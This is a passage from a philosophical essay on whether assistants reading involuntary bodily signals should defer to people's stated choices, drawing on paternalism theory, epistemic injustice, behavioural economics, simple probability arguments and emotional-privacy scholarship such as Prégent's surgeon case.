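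The reverse case is less troubling for someone who thinks words should win. If a woman says yes but looks frightened, her partner can stop without deciding which theory of consent is correct, because her "yes" permits him to go ahead but doesn't oblige him to. A contrary signal can therefore be a good reason not to do something a person has allowed, even though it could never justify doing something she has refused.

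### Not being believed about oneself

Groll's and Moran's arguments mainly protect decisions. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) offers some protection to plain reports as well. Fricker describes what she calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than he deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is.

Her central example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is falsely accused of raping a white woman. He testifies that he used to help her with chores because he felt sorry for her, and the prosecutor treats this as an outrage. Robinson also admits that he ran away because he was scared, and the prosecutor asks why he would be scared if he had a clear conscience. Robinson was scared because he knew how white people would treat a black man in his position.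 He had tried to explain this, but the prosecutor took his fear as a sign of guilt.

Anyone who uses a racing heart to dismiss what a person says about himself can repeat the prosecutor's mistake. Being disbelieved in this way is particularly hurtful because the person may be the only witness to what he feels. A machine needn't have the prosecutor's prejudice, and a system that applied the same doubt to everyone's word wouldn't fit Fricker's definition. But people decide whose word to check with the system. An insurer that looked for signs of stress only in claimants from poor districts would be building a prejudice into its procedure, even if the sensor itself were neutral.

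Fricker's argument is compatible with using bodily evidence. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which she uses as an example, Tom Robinson's lawyer shows that his client's left arm is useless and that the woman's bruises suggest a left-handed attacker. This evidence supports Robinson's word, but the jury convicts him anyway. The injustice is giving people less credibility than they have earned, so the argument protects a person's word only to the extent that the person is reliable. A doctor does no injustice by doubting a patient who has said for years that he sleeps well but whose recordings show him waking forty times a night.

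### Words that aren't free or aren't one's own

Few defenders of this view think that a person's words should always win. They give authority to what people say freely, and a "yes" given under threat doesn't permit anything. For example, a worker who tells her manager that she is happy to stay late may be saying so because she is afraid of losing her job. Her skin conductance might then be a better guide to her feelings than her answer.

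Even when pressure invalidates what a person says, an involuntary signal doesn't replace their words. If a worker's agreement is void, the manager has no permission. Similarly, if a patient turns down an operation because her husband is glaring at her, her visible tension doesn't give the doctor consent to operate. The doctor should send the husband out of the room and ask her again.

Deprivation can distort what people want even when nobody is coercing them. A woman who grew up hearing that education is for men may sincerely say that she doesn't want any. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that has narrowed to fit the options available. Enoch argues that when injustice has shaped such a preference, the person is less autonomous in holding it. He also distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and non-alienation is living by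 commitments that are really one's own. The woman's preference may not be fully her own, but that doesn't give someone else the final say.

There is also little reason to expect the woman's involuntary responses to be free of her upbringing's influence. Her pulse may well be steadier in the kitchen than in a classroom because of how she was raised, just as Huckleberry Finn's upbringing made him feel guilty about helping Jim escape slavery. A better remedy is to give her a real chance of an education and let her find out whether she wants it.

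### Can a person's will really shut out her own good?

Van Oosterum makes a more fundamental objection. Groll and Enoch both want to hold that paternalism is usually wrong but sometimes permissible, and he argues that exclusionary reasons can't support this position.

Van Oosterum adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A young man is upset about a passing disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted, and intends to end his life. He is competent, and he knows that he would probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks the young man's friends may stop him for his own sake, and most people would surely agree. But if his will excludes his own good from the reasons his friends may consider, they may not stop him on that ground. If his good can count once enough is at stake, then it was never excluded, and his will is just a very strong reason against stopping him. Raz had already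 warned that exclusionary reasons lose what is distinctive about them if they have to compete in weight with the reasons they exclude.

One possible solution is that a person's will excludes her good from consideration only up to some threshold of harm. Van Oosterum finds any such threshold arbitrary. If death can count as a reason to step in, he asks, why not excruciating pain? He would drop exclusion and weigh the reasons instead. A person's well-being would always count, but how much would depend on the case. In the young man's case, the rest of his life is at stake, which strengthens the reason to step in. The choice also means little to him, which weakens the reason to leave him alone.

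Enoch's defenders might reply that people who stop the young man wrong him but still do the right thing, just as someone might rightly break a promise to meet a friend in order to help a stranger hit by a car. Van Oosterum shows that this reply doesn't help Parry, who thinks that once a person competently refuses, her good no longer counts at all toward justifying interference. The reply looks more promising for Groll and Enoch, who think her good is still a reason, but one that others usually shouldn't act on.

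Van Oosterum is right that a person's words can't always win, no matter what is lost by following them. But weighing them against other considerations also has a bad result when a machine does it. Lunch doesn't matter much to the diner, so the reason to defer to her about it is weak. The pleasure she would get from the cake is also small, but it might slightly outweigh that reason. An assistant that handles dozens of minor choices for her every day could overrule her on each of them by a narrow margin, until she was running very little of her own life. To avoid this, the assistant needs a standing policy of not reconsidering her instructions every time other reasons seem slightly stronger, which is more or less what exclusion was meant to provide. Such a policy can have exceptions for emergencies, as speed limits do for ambulances. Nobody can say exactly where an emergency begins, but the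 policy can still work with a somewhat arbitrary line, as speed limits do.

### Orders, reports and silence

These arguments are reasons to follow the diner's instructions and refusals, including "stop tracking my eyes". They are much weaker reasons to believe what she reports about herself. If she says she slept well or isn't stressed, the assistant can quietly doubt her when the evidence is good enough, provided it doesn't use the doubt to get round an instruction.

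The view's implications are less clear for matters a person has never mentioned, such as which song should play next. Groll's account is strict about such cases. He imagines that Sabina secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debts. Ernest has never considered that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against his will, but Groll still counts it as paternalism. He doesn't count ordinary presents as paternalistic, because the giver can usually assume tacit permission.

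Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, thinks that Groll has misidentified the right at stake. Amy knows that her co-worker Sam likes reading, so she buys him a book for his birthday. Sam never gave her permission, and they aren't close enough for her to assume it, but she obviously doesn't owe him an apology. In a second version, Sam has told her that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, but she gives him one anyway, hoping to improve him. This time she does wrong him, and Sheintul's explanation is that she has taken over a decision that was Sam's to make.

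Sheintul's line is easier for an assistant to follow. Choosing a song based on the diner's heart rate is like buying the first book, and continuing to do it after she has asked for her own playlist is like buying the second. But Sam can see the book and tell Amy not to buy him another, while the diner may hear many songs without learning that the assistant chose them based on her heart rate. Her silence can count as tacit permission only if she knows the assistant is doing this.

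## The view that a signal should only prompt a question

An assistant that suspects the diner would rather have cake can ask her, instead of ordering it or keeping quiet. On the third view, a contrary signal can justify nothing more than asking. Her pupils may give the assistant a reason to doubt what she said, but only she can settle the doubt. Her answer is structurally decisive in Groll's sense, however good the evidence that prompted the question.

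### Making sure she means it

This view comes from soft paternalism, which permits interference only to check or ensure that a choice is informed and voluntary. Mill gives the standard example in *On Liberty*, where a man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky and the man is in his right mind, Mill would just warn him, since nobody else can judge whether crossing is worth the risk to him.

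The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a general principle in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or when a brief intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure and intoxication can make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg also wanted a higher standard of voluntariness for choices that are dangerous or hard to undo, so someone giving away a kidney should face more questions than someone ordering lunch.

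Some sensors could help with this kind of check. Suppose the diner has told her assistant that she is allergic to peanuts. She orders a satay salad, and the eye tracker shows that she never looked at the menu line that lists peanuts. Like the man at the bridge, she may not know what she is about to do. The assistant has much weaker grounds for a check when her pupils widen at the cake, because people can be tempted by something and know exactly what they are turning down. Under soft paternalism, signals of what a person has noticed therefore matter more than signals of what she feels.

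### Discarding a choice without making another

Economists face a similar problem when people choose inconsistently. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each decision as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is a feature of the situation, such as where the cake stands on the counter, that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect anyone's judgement of which option is better. An option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, she chooses neither unambiguously over the other, and Bernheim and Rangel leave open which is better for her.

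They also let analysts discard some choices before applying this test, and evidence from the body can help identify which ones. Bernheim imagines someone who picks A when he hears the options described, but B when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows damage to his visual system, he probably missed some of the facts when he picked B, so his choice of A is the better guide.

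Bernheim and Rangel apply the idea to addiction. They argue that addictive drugs disrupt the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so familiar cues produce exaggerated forecasts of pleasure. A recovering alcoholic may drink whenever he is with other drinkers, yet at other times he would gladly commit in advance to not drinking. Bernheim and Rangel would follow his wish to commit, because the decision to drink probably rests on a faulty forecast.

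In both cases, evidence about the brain does not supply a preference to replace the person's own choices. If the alcoholic had never wanted to bind himself, an economist would have no such choice to follow. Bernheim and Rangel describe their test as the most discerning one that "never overrules choice".

They are writing about how to judge a person's welfare, often from a distance, whereas an assistant can talk to the diner. If she has made only one choice, and didn't notice the peanuts when she made it, discarding that choice leaves the assistant with nothing to follow until she makes another. Bernheim himself asks why anyone would use brain scans to predict people's answers to questions about their happiness when they could just ask.

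In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) explains a stricter test for mistakes that Bernheim later proposed. A choice is a mistake only if the person had the information to understand the options but misunderstood them, and would have chosen differently had they understood. An eye tracker may provide evidence that the diner overlooked the peanuts. It is a poor guide to whether she would still order the salad if she knew about them, and the obvious way to find out is to tell her.

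### Is there a true preference underneath?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to any attempt to find what people really prefer by removing errors from their choices. They think this approach assumes that each of us contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

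One of their examples is an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it typically wanted $7.12. Being given the mug first is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this which price was the mistake, or what a student who made no mistake would have said.

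They also invent a character called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man named Joe. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is displayed prominently. Thoma reports that Sugden thinks SuperReasoner would not be immune to this effect, because he has the same feelings as Joe, and no amount of intelligence or memory determines how much he should care about taste compared with health.

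Infante and colleagues extend their criticism to Bernheim and Rangel because Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices made with impaired reasoning and look for consistency in the rest. Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel, arguing that their approach doesn't need an inner rational agent. On this account, people have desires about features of their options, such as wanting food that is tasty, healthy and cheap, and form a preference between dishes only when they have to choose. Someone who misreads the menu can then make a mistake by her own standards. If her desires don't favour either dish, she has no true preference to recover, and Bernheim and Rangel's test allows for that.

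This is a good defence of Bernheim and Rangel, but it doesn't support calculating the diner's true preference from her pupils. Thoma warns that clear evidence of which choice was a mistake is hard to get, "short of talking to the agent". Asking her also avoids the objection about an inner rational agent, because she can make up her mind when asked.

Her answer may still depend on when she is asked. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers chose a snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. A company that asked customers about cake only in the late afternoon would be steering them while appearing to consult them.

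### How much doubt a contrary signal should raise

Suppose the diner wants either salad or cake, her words are right 90 per cent of the time, and the assistant's reading of her body is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that they err independently, so the signal is equally reliable whether or not her words are right. ("Right" needs some standard, such as which dish she says that evening she would rather have had.)

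Over 100 lunches, what she says is right 90 times and wrong 10 times. The signal wrongly contradicts her at 20 per cent of the 90, which is 18 lunches, and correctly contradicts her at 80 per cent of the 10, which is 8 lunches. So the signal contradicts her at 26 lunches, and she is right at 18 of them, or about 69 per cent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the assistant looks at the signal, the odds that her words are right are 9:1. A contrary signal is four times as likely when her words are wrong as when they are right (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds fall to 9/4, or 2.25:1. If the signal's accuracy is *a*, the odds after a contrary signal are 9(1 − *a*)/*a*, so her words are more likely to be wrong than right only when *a* is above 0.9. The chatbot model that Chang and colleagues built was right 64 per cent of the time. After a contrary signal of that accuracy, her words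 would still be about 84 per cent likely to be right.

The errors may not be independent, since a noisy restaurant might both make her misspeak and disturb the sensor. Suppose the signal is still right at 80 lunches overall, but is wrong at 5 of the 10 where her words are wrong. It must also be wrong at 15 of the other 90. The two conflict at 20 lunches, and she is right at 15 of them, or 75 per cent. With only two options, exactly one source is wrong in any conflict. So if the signal is wrong more often overall than her words are, her words are more likely to be right when the two conflict, no matter how their errors are related.

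The assistant is more likely to be misled when several signals share the same error. If two independent signals that were each 80 per cent accurate contradicted her, her words would be only 36 per cent likely to be right. But pupil size and heart rate both respond to arousal. If both are reacting to the effort of resisting the cake, the second signal may add nothing, and her words may still be 69 per cent likely to be right. In that case, an engineer who treated the signals as independent would have the assistant reject her words when they were probably right.

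### Obeying, overriding and asking

Whether the assistant should ask also depends on how bad its mistakes are. If a wrong order counts as a loss of 1, then after one contrary signal the expected loss is 0.31 from obeying her and 0.69 from overriding her. Suppose a question adds a loss of 0.05 because it interrupts her, and that after thinking again she answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. The expected loss from asking is then 0.05 for the interruption plus 0.05 for the remaining errors, or 0.10 in total.

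That advantage disappears if she just repeats herself, because the assistant would have learned nothing and the loss would be 0.36, slightly higher than if it had obeyed her without asking. "Did you see that the satay has peanuts?" is therefore a better question than "Are you sure?"

The table shows the results when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. The figures for asking assume the worst case, in which all her wrong answers are the more serious kind.

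| Cost of mistakes | Obey | Override | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Wrongly obeying costs 10 | 3.08 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Wrongly obeying costs 20 | 6.15 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| Wrongly overriding costs 10 | 0.31 | 6.92 | 0.55 |

When wrongly obeying her is twenty times as bad as wrongly overriding her, as it might be with a severe allergy, the assistant does best to override her without asking, because even a small chance that she gets the answer wrong is too great a risk. When wrongly overriding her is ten times as bad as wrongly obeying her, the assistant does best to obey her without asking. Suppose a recovering alcoholic turns down a glass of wine while his pulse quickens. Asking whether he is sure might correct a mistaken refusal, but it might also talk him into drinking.

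So the arithmetic doesn't support a rule that a signal should only prompt a question. People who favour that rule need Groll's argument about authority to show that a competent person's answer isn't just one more estimate for the assistant to weigh. Feinberg's sliding standard gives them a partial reply to the allergy case. The assistant could refuse to count a hurried "yes, fine" as an answer and wait until the diner confirms that she knows about the peanuts.

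### Undoing a letter and offering help

Some people who can't speak or move can spell words with a device that reads their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The device guesses each letter and displays it. When the guess is wrong, the person's brain often produces an error-related potential, a brief change in electrical activity that follows noticing a mistake. Some of these devices detect this change and delete the letter.

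Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder tested such a speller on eleven people in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (2012). The speller detected the error signals with 89 per cent accuracy on average, and people spelled 49 per cent faster with error detection than without it. Those who had spelled least accurately gained the most.

The reasoning about the diner's words helps explain why. Suppose the detector is 89 per cent accurate for both right and wrong letters. If the speller guesses 90 letters in 100 correctly, the detector deletes about 9 of the 10 wrong letters, but also about 10 of the right ones. If the speller guesses only 70 correctly, the detector deletes about 27 wrong letters and 8 right ones.

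The speller acts on the signal without asking, but it doesn't override the person's stated preference. The letter it deletes was its own guess, which she never endorsed, and she can then choose again. If the speller altered a sentence after she had approved it, it would be using the signal to override what she said.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tested a system that comes closer to asking. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while electrodes on two fingers measured their skin conductance and software tracked their mouse. Rising skin conductance, long hesitations or repeated changes of direction could trigger a pop-up offering help, which participants could accept, decline or ignore. Those who accepted selected the words that puzzled them, and a language model explained those words. Such offers are useful because, in earlier surveys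 that Liu and colleagues cite, often fewer than 10 per cent of people used optional explanations.

After each question, the system adjusted how readily it offered help. If someone declined an offer and answered correctly, the system became much less likely to offer help. If it had offered nothing and the person answered wrongly, it became much more likely to do so. The researchers compared this version with one that made the opposite adjustments and one that adjusted at random.

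People answered 62 per cent of questions correctly with the sensible adjustments, 55 per cent with the random ones and 51 per cent with the reversed ones. The researchers' headline gain of 21 points is measured from an initial round, before the system was adapting to participants, in which people got 41 per cent right. The differences between the three versions are a fairer measure of good timing. People also accepted 68 per cent of offers with the sensible adjustments, 44 per cent with the random ones and 39 per cent with the reversed ones.

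This is encouraging evidence for offering help that people can decline, but weaker evidence for reading their bodily signals. All three versions used the same sensors and differed only in how they learned from people's answers and their responses to offers, so the experiment can't show how much the skin conductance readings contributed. Even the best version's estimate of whether participants needed help matched their own on only 61 per cent of questions. That version also relied on having the correct answers, which don't exist for a choice such as what to have for lunch.

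### When asking does harm

Liu's participants mostly welcomed the interruptions, although the best-timed version made an average of 14 offers in 20 questions. Thirty of the 32 said the system generally didn't disrupt their work. But some began to wait for its help and became frustrated when none came, and the researchers worry that people could come to rely on it too much.

Questions about preferences can also wear people down. In the lunch example, the assistant would question 26 orders in 100, and the diner would have been right the first time in 18 of them. If she usually orders salad, most of these questions will push her towards cake. She may eventually say yes just to stop them, and a company that profits from cake has little reason to prevent this. The assistant could limit the pressure by asking only once, remembering the answer, and questioning an order for cake just as readily when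 she looks reluctant. Asking even a second time may be too much if she has clearly refused.

A question can also reveal what the sensor detected. If the assistant asks a guest aloud, "Are you sure you don't want wine?", everyone at the table learns that it detected a sign that she did. She may be hiding a pregnancy or a drinking problem. Asking on a private screen keeps the signal from the other guests, but she still learns that the assistant has been watching her, perhaps when she hoped nobody had noticed.

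Hiding the reason for the question isn't a good solution, because she can't object to monitoring she doesn't know about. Liu and colleagues didn't tell participants what triggered the offers, but they suggest that future systems briefly explain the reason, such as that the person had paused. Disclosing only that sensors are in use may not be enough. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had people debate a chatbot that could use their heart rate and pupil size, and told them so halfway through. One participant said afterwards that they still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Wei and colleagues recommend showing people when a system is using such data and letting them turn this off without losing the service.

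### Pausing but never starting

A stricter rule would let a signal stop or delay an action but never start one. If the diner orders cake and looks uneasy, the assistant may hold the order while it checks with her. If she orders salad but looks longingly at the cake, it may not order the cake. Mill's official also only stops an action when he turns the man back from the bridge.

The rule avoids the most obvious abuses, but a delay can hurt people too. Suppose a bank pauses transfers when a customer's voice sounds strained. The pause might stop a man from sending his savings to a fraudster, but it might also hold up a woman paying the deposit on a flat so she can leave a violent husband tonight. If customers' words and the signal were as reliable as in the lunch example, more than two-thirds of the pauses would affect people who meant what they said. Habitually anxious customers would probably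 wait more often than calm ones making the same request.

Stopping isn't always the cautious option either. If a pharmacy automatically renews a man's heart medication, cancelling the next delivery because he seems reluctant could kill him. The rule also needs an exception for people who can't reply. Some watches call for help when the wearer has a hard fall and doesn't respond to a prompt, and a strict ban on starting anything without an answer would prevent that call even if the wearer were unconscious.

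This view also needs a clear way to end a pause. If the bank keeps the money until the woman sounds calm, her voice is overriding her instruction. The decision remains hers only if the bank releases the money once she confirms that she understands the risk and wants to go ahead, even if her voice is still shaking.

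## The view that the signals should be off limits

On the fourth view, no system should read the diner's involuntary signals without her permission, even if it then does exactly what she says. The other three views all let the glasses track her eyes and disagree only about what the assistant may do afterwards, but she might object to the tracking itself. If the assistant has no reading of her, it has only her words, "the salad, please", to act on, so the conflict never arises.

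People can usually keep a thought private by not saying it. A diner who wants cake can decide not to mention it, but she can't stop her pupils from widening, so a sensor that measures them takes away her choice to keep that desire private.

### More than brain recordings

Lawmakers concerned about mental privacy have mostly tried to protect recordings of the brain. Magee and colleagues think this is too narrow. A brain recording is sensitive because of what someone can infer from it, and recordings of the eyes, heart and facial muscles can support the same inferences. Among the studies they cite, one predicted people's personality traits from their eye movements. Another linked attraction between strangers on a blind date to how closely their bodily responses synchronized.

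They therefore propose a broader category, cognitive biometric data, which covers brain recordings and any other data from biometric or bodily sensors that someone could use to infer a mental state. Mental states here include thoughts, emotions and "conative" states, such as desires and intentions. The assistant measures the diner's pupils to try to infer conative states.

A raised pulse reveals much more about a person when it is paired with a record of what they were looking at when it rose. Brittan Heller calls this combination "biometric psychography". Glasses with a camera and a pulse sensor can collect both kinds of data, and a law that protected only brain recordings would still allow this.

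The broader category also has an unclear boundary. Response time can hint at what someone wants, but a clock isn't obviously a bodily sensor. Magee and colleagues accept that some cases will be unclear, and they would leave those to guidance from regulators.

They would allow the sensors, but they want companies to get explicit consent before processing such data, collect only what a stated purpose requires, keep it secure, and let people see, correct and delete it. The right to correct matters most for the conclusions a company draws, since the diner might well want to correct "craves cake" but has little reason to correct her recorded pulse.

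### If the machine were always right

The philosopher Alexandra Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, asks what would be wrong with emotion-reading software that worked well. Critics usually object that it works poorly. She imagines a system that combines facial, vocal and bodily signals, allows for differences between people and cultures, and reliably identifies what someone feels as they feel it.

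Her argument starts from the expressions people make on purpose. A mother might smile to encourage her toddler to take a few more steps, for example, not to report her mood. People rely heavily on such expressions to apologise, reassure someone or be tactful.

Suppose a man is still irritated with his sister but knows he was in the wrong. He lowers his voice, looks sorry and apologises. On Prégent's account, he is sincere if he stands by the apology and acts on it, even if the irritation takes another day to fade. But if his sister's phone displays "irritation" while he speaks, she may well conclude that he doesn't mean it. A nurse who hides her worry to calm a patient would have the same problem, as would a teacher who hides his frustration from a struggling pupil.

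These acts depend on other people seeing some of what we feel, but not all of it. The sister normally treats her brother's face as a clue, which she can reconsider or ask him about. Prégent calls this "epistemic friction". A trusted reading removes the friction because she no longer needs to ask. Prégent fears that people would use detected feelings to settle whether someone is sincere, trustworthy or even good, a condition she calls affective determinism.

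A more accurate sensor would make all this worse, because it would give the sister more reason to believe the phone over her brother. So accuracy alone doesn't justify using the system. Better sensors strengthen Prégent's argument, even though they weaken Mill's claim that people know themselves best.

A similar disagreement has arisen over the European Union's ban on inferring emotions in schools. Some commentators worry that the ban rests on the technology's flaws and would no longer be justified once engineers fixed them. *Teaching without emotions* disagrees, arguing that the main problem is the imbalance of power between institutions and individuals. A pupil can't easily contest what her school concludes from her face, however good the software is.

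One objection to Prégent is that people would adapt. If every phone showed that people are irritated when they apologise, the sister might learn to ignore it. Prégent answers that whatever replaced today's apologies wouldn't serve the same purpose, because people could no longer commit themselves to an attitude before they fully felt it, as someone can now by saying "I forgive you" while still learning to forgive.

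This seems too pessimistic. Most people already know that someone can forgive them before feeling forgiving, and they value the forgiveness anyway. But people might adapt much more easily to knowing that hosts are sometimes bored than to seeing "bored" appear over their host's head halfway through their story.

### The surgeon

In her dissertation, *Emotional privacy* (2026), Prégent describes a senior surgeon named Marie who is in a bitter custody dispute. After a rough morning, Marie arrives at the hospital glad to have something else to concentrate on. A screen linked to the hospital's emotion monitors reads "Not emotionally ready to proceed." It blocks her from signing pre-operative orders and displays an invitation to a well-being debrief, while nurses and doctors look up in surprise.

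The monitor correctly detects that Marie is upset. But she had kept the dispute out of the hospital, and her colleagues knew her for her composure. Now they see it as a front, and she loses some of her authority. Prégent writes in Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* that Marie has to explain what is happening at home and justify why she can still operate, when the system has already made the decision.

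The monitor is right about Marie's feelings, but part of the problem is the hospital's assumption that a surgeon with those feelings will operate badly. Even a perfect reading of her emotions could be a poor guide to how well she will operate, and her record on similar days would be better evidence. If distressed surgeons turned out to harm more patients, the patients would have a strong claim to some kind of check, because Marie's fitness to operate isn't a matter for her alone.

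Prégent allows for this by treating emotional privacy as a moral right that strong enough reasons can outweigh. She would have the hospital use confidential checks unless it could show that only a visible alert keeps patients safe. That would spare Marie the stares. But if the check could lock her out, she would still have to explain her private life to somebody.

Prégent also expects an objection from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, who has argued that a street camera is not essentially different from a person watching from a window. He has made a similar argument about reading minds with brain technology, since people guess at each other's thoughts all the time. Prégent replies that many small improvements can add up to a difference in kind, as they did when mobile phones became pocket computers. The machine she imagines reads everyone continuously and in one direction, whereas people make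 mistakes when they read each other and can be corrected.

She more or less assumes that the machine has crossed this line, so Ryberg might not be persuaded. But his comparison also leaves out that a woman who catches her neighbour staring can stare back or draw the curtains, and that his guesses about her mood won't lock her out of her job.

### A preference that doesn't exist yet

Prégent is mainly concerned with readings that other people see or act on, so her argument has less force against an assistant that measures the diner's pupils but doesn't share the readings.

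Lowry Pressly's book *The Right to Oblivion* objects to that as well. As Laas explains in *Privaatsus kui õigus tundmatusele*, a commentary for Estonian public radio, Pressly thinks the main purpose of privacy is to protect people against the creation of information about them. Suppose someone asks a man about his religious beliefs and he answers that they are private. He may have no settled view to hide, and may not want to adopt one yet. If he had to answer, people would keep labeling him by a view he had not settled on.

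A profile that listed the diner as "prefers cake" would do something similar. On Moran's account, she was still making up her mind when her pupils widened. If the glasses record that reaction as a preference, they record a decision she had not yet made, and next week's menu may reflect it.

### A right to opacity

Georgios Bouchagiar, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wants an absolute ban on the state reading people's hidden emotions. Writing for the European Law Blog in 2026, he proposed a human right to "opacity", which would protect emotional states that other people can't see, including ones the person isn't yet conscious of. The police could not use AI to infer these states, and courts could not admit the results as evidence.

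Bouchagiar thinks classifying inferred emotions as sensitive data is not enough, because the police could still rely on exceptions for the public interest. The right he proposes would have no such exceptions. The right Prégent proposes would also bind employers, friends and the public, but she would let other interests outweigh it.

The word "opacity" was already used in European privacy law, where De Hert and Gutwirth's *Privacy, data protection and law enforcement* paired "opacity of the individual" with "transparency of power". According to Privacy Guides' *No Right to Remain Silent* (2026), a 2017 policy document commissioned by the Council of Europe recommended a right not to be electronically measured, analysed or coached. That right would apply to the diner's glasses, but Bouchagiar's proposal would not, because a company makes them.

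An absolute rule makes sense for the police, who could nearly always name a public interest to justify an exception. Drawing the line at what humans can't see is harder to justify. An officer may watch a suspect sweat and draw his own conclusions, even poor ones, but the rule would forbid using a machine to measure her pulse more carefully. Bouchagiar's best defence may be that people have some practice at hiding what others can see, but have had no reason to learn to hide signals that others can't.

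### People who want to be read

Some people can spell words only through a brain-reading device, and they would lose that means of communicating if such readings were off limits altogether. The more reasonable version of the view forbids only readings taken without the person's permission, so these people could still use their devices.

Prégent herself accepts that emotion recognition could help doctors detect neurological disorders early and help some people recognise what others feel. She also suggests using it in dementia care, to alert staff when residents who can no longer describe pain or fear become distressed. These residents may also be unable to give permission, so a strict permission rule would exclude some of the people the sensors could help most. Somebody else would have to decide for them, as with Groll's patient Carl. The signal also has less to override when a person can't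 say what she wants.

Safety is a different kind of exception because it can justify reading the signals of people who object. Motor24's *A UE ultrapassou com os automóveis a linha vermelha do admissível*, a Portuguese opinion piece, complains that drivers can't permanently switch off the cameras that watch their eyes in new European cars. It argues that a private car is an extension of the home, which is a weak argument on a public road, where an inattentive driver can kill someone. Its doubts about the assurance that the images never leave the car are more persuasive, because that assurance depends on software that a remote update could change.

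People's willingness to have their signals read also depends on who is reading them and why. Someone who wears a heart monitor for her cardiologist may not be willing to wear one for her manager. *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* found that the workers and patients it surveyed generally viewed having their emotions inferred unfavourably, and that context affected their judgements.

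### Agreeing to reveal what one doesn't know

Letting people opt in may be enough. Magee and colleagues recommend letting users change their consent at any time as their circumstances change, instead of having them click through a form once.

Prégent thinks consent works for brief readings in places where people haven't come to exchange feelings. Airport passengers might agree to emotion analysis at a checkpoint in return for faster screening, although she concedes that their need to travel puts them under some pressure. She doesn't think Marie's consent could work the same way. Marie can agree to be monitored as a surgeon, but the sensor can't separate her feelings about surgery from her feelings as a mother in a custody dispute. Her agreement also affects her colleagues, because once most surgeons in a hospital have accepted the monitor, one who refuses will look as if she has something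 to hide.

Another of Prégent's cases shows a deeper problem. Alfred wants to manage his stress, so he wears glasses and a watch that sense his emotions. During a dinner with close friends, the devices detect sexual desire whenever one friend's spouse speaks. His phone displays "arousal spike (87%)", and two other guests see it.

Alfred freely agreed to wear the device, but he did so to learn about his stress, and he could hardly have known what it would pick up at dinner. Someone who answers a question usually has a rough idea of what she is revealing, whereas an involuntary signal may reveal something about her that she doesn't yet know herself.

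Bertin Martens, a researcher at the think tank Bruegel, has a similar doubt about personal data in general. According to Eunews' *GDPR data consent is “fiction”, according to a Bruegel study* (2026), Martens argues that even a perfectly clear and impartial consent form could not tell people how sharing their data would affect them, because companies combine and analyse it in ways that individuals can't predict.

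People can consent to revealing something about themselves without knowing what it will be. Patients agree to a biopsy without knowing what it will find, and their consent is valid partly because they know who will see the result and what it is for. The diner could consent to a pulse sensor on similar terms if the readings were used only to warn her of heart trouble and shared with nobody else. She would then know what could happen to her as a result, even without knowing what her pulse might reveal.

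HTC listed the purpose "to understand you and your preferences". Consent to that purpose gives her no such protection, because it puts no real limit on what the company may look for or do with what it finds. Alfred's device could meet the stricter standard fairly easily. Prégent suggests replacing the notifications with charts that he has to open himself.

Martens hopes that AI agents might eventually deal with companies on people's behalf, provided the agents are neutral. An assistant whose maker earns a commission on cake, for example, would not be neutral.

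### Do these data need rights of their own?

Some critics agree that brain and body data need protection but see no need for new rights. *Brain Data in Context* (2024) argues that the privacy problems of brain-reading technology are, at least for now, no different from those of gene sequencing or online surveillance. It warns that treating brain data as special could weaken efforts to improve privacy law for everything else.

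Some writers recommend Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A nurse may pass a patient's pulse reading to the doctor, for example, but not to the patient's employer. On this approach, where a reading goes matters more than whether it came from the brain or the wrist.

Nissenbaum's theory is consistent with Magee and colleagues' view that brain recordings aren't unique, and it explains why Alfred's stress data should not have reached the dinner table. Prégent objects that it depends too much on existing norms. Once Marie's hospital has written the monitor into its procedures, sending her readings to the coordinator is the norm. The theory does include a second step, which is to ask whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one. That would give Marie a good argument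 when the hospital proposed the monitor, but she might have a harder time ten years later, when nobody remembered working without it.

Someone could accept all of Prégent's criticism and still think that a strong general privacy law, with strict limits on purpose, would protect Marie just as well as a separate right to emotional privacy would. Prégent's case for a separate right is strongest where the harm doesn't come from misused data. In another of her examples, a minister apologises on television after a teenager's killing, and viewers' phones rate the minister's remorse at 10 per cent. Nobody has stolen or leaked any data, but commentators discuss the score instead of what the minister said.

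### A headset that keeps gaze to itself

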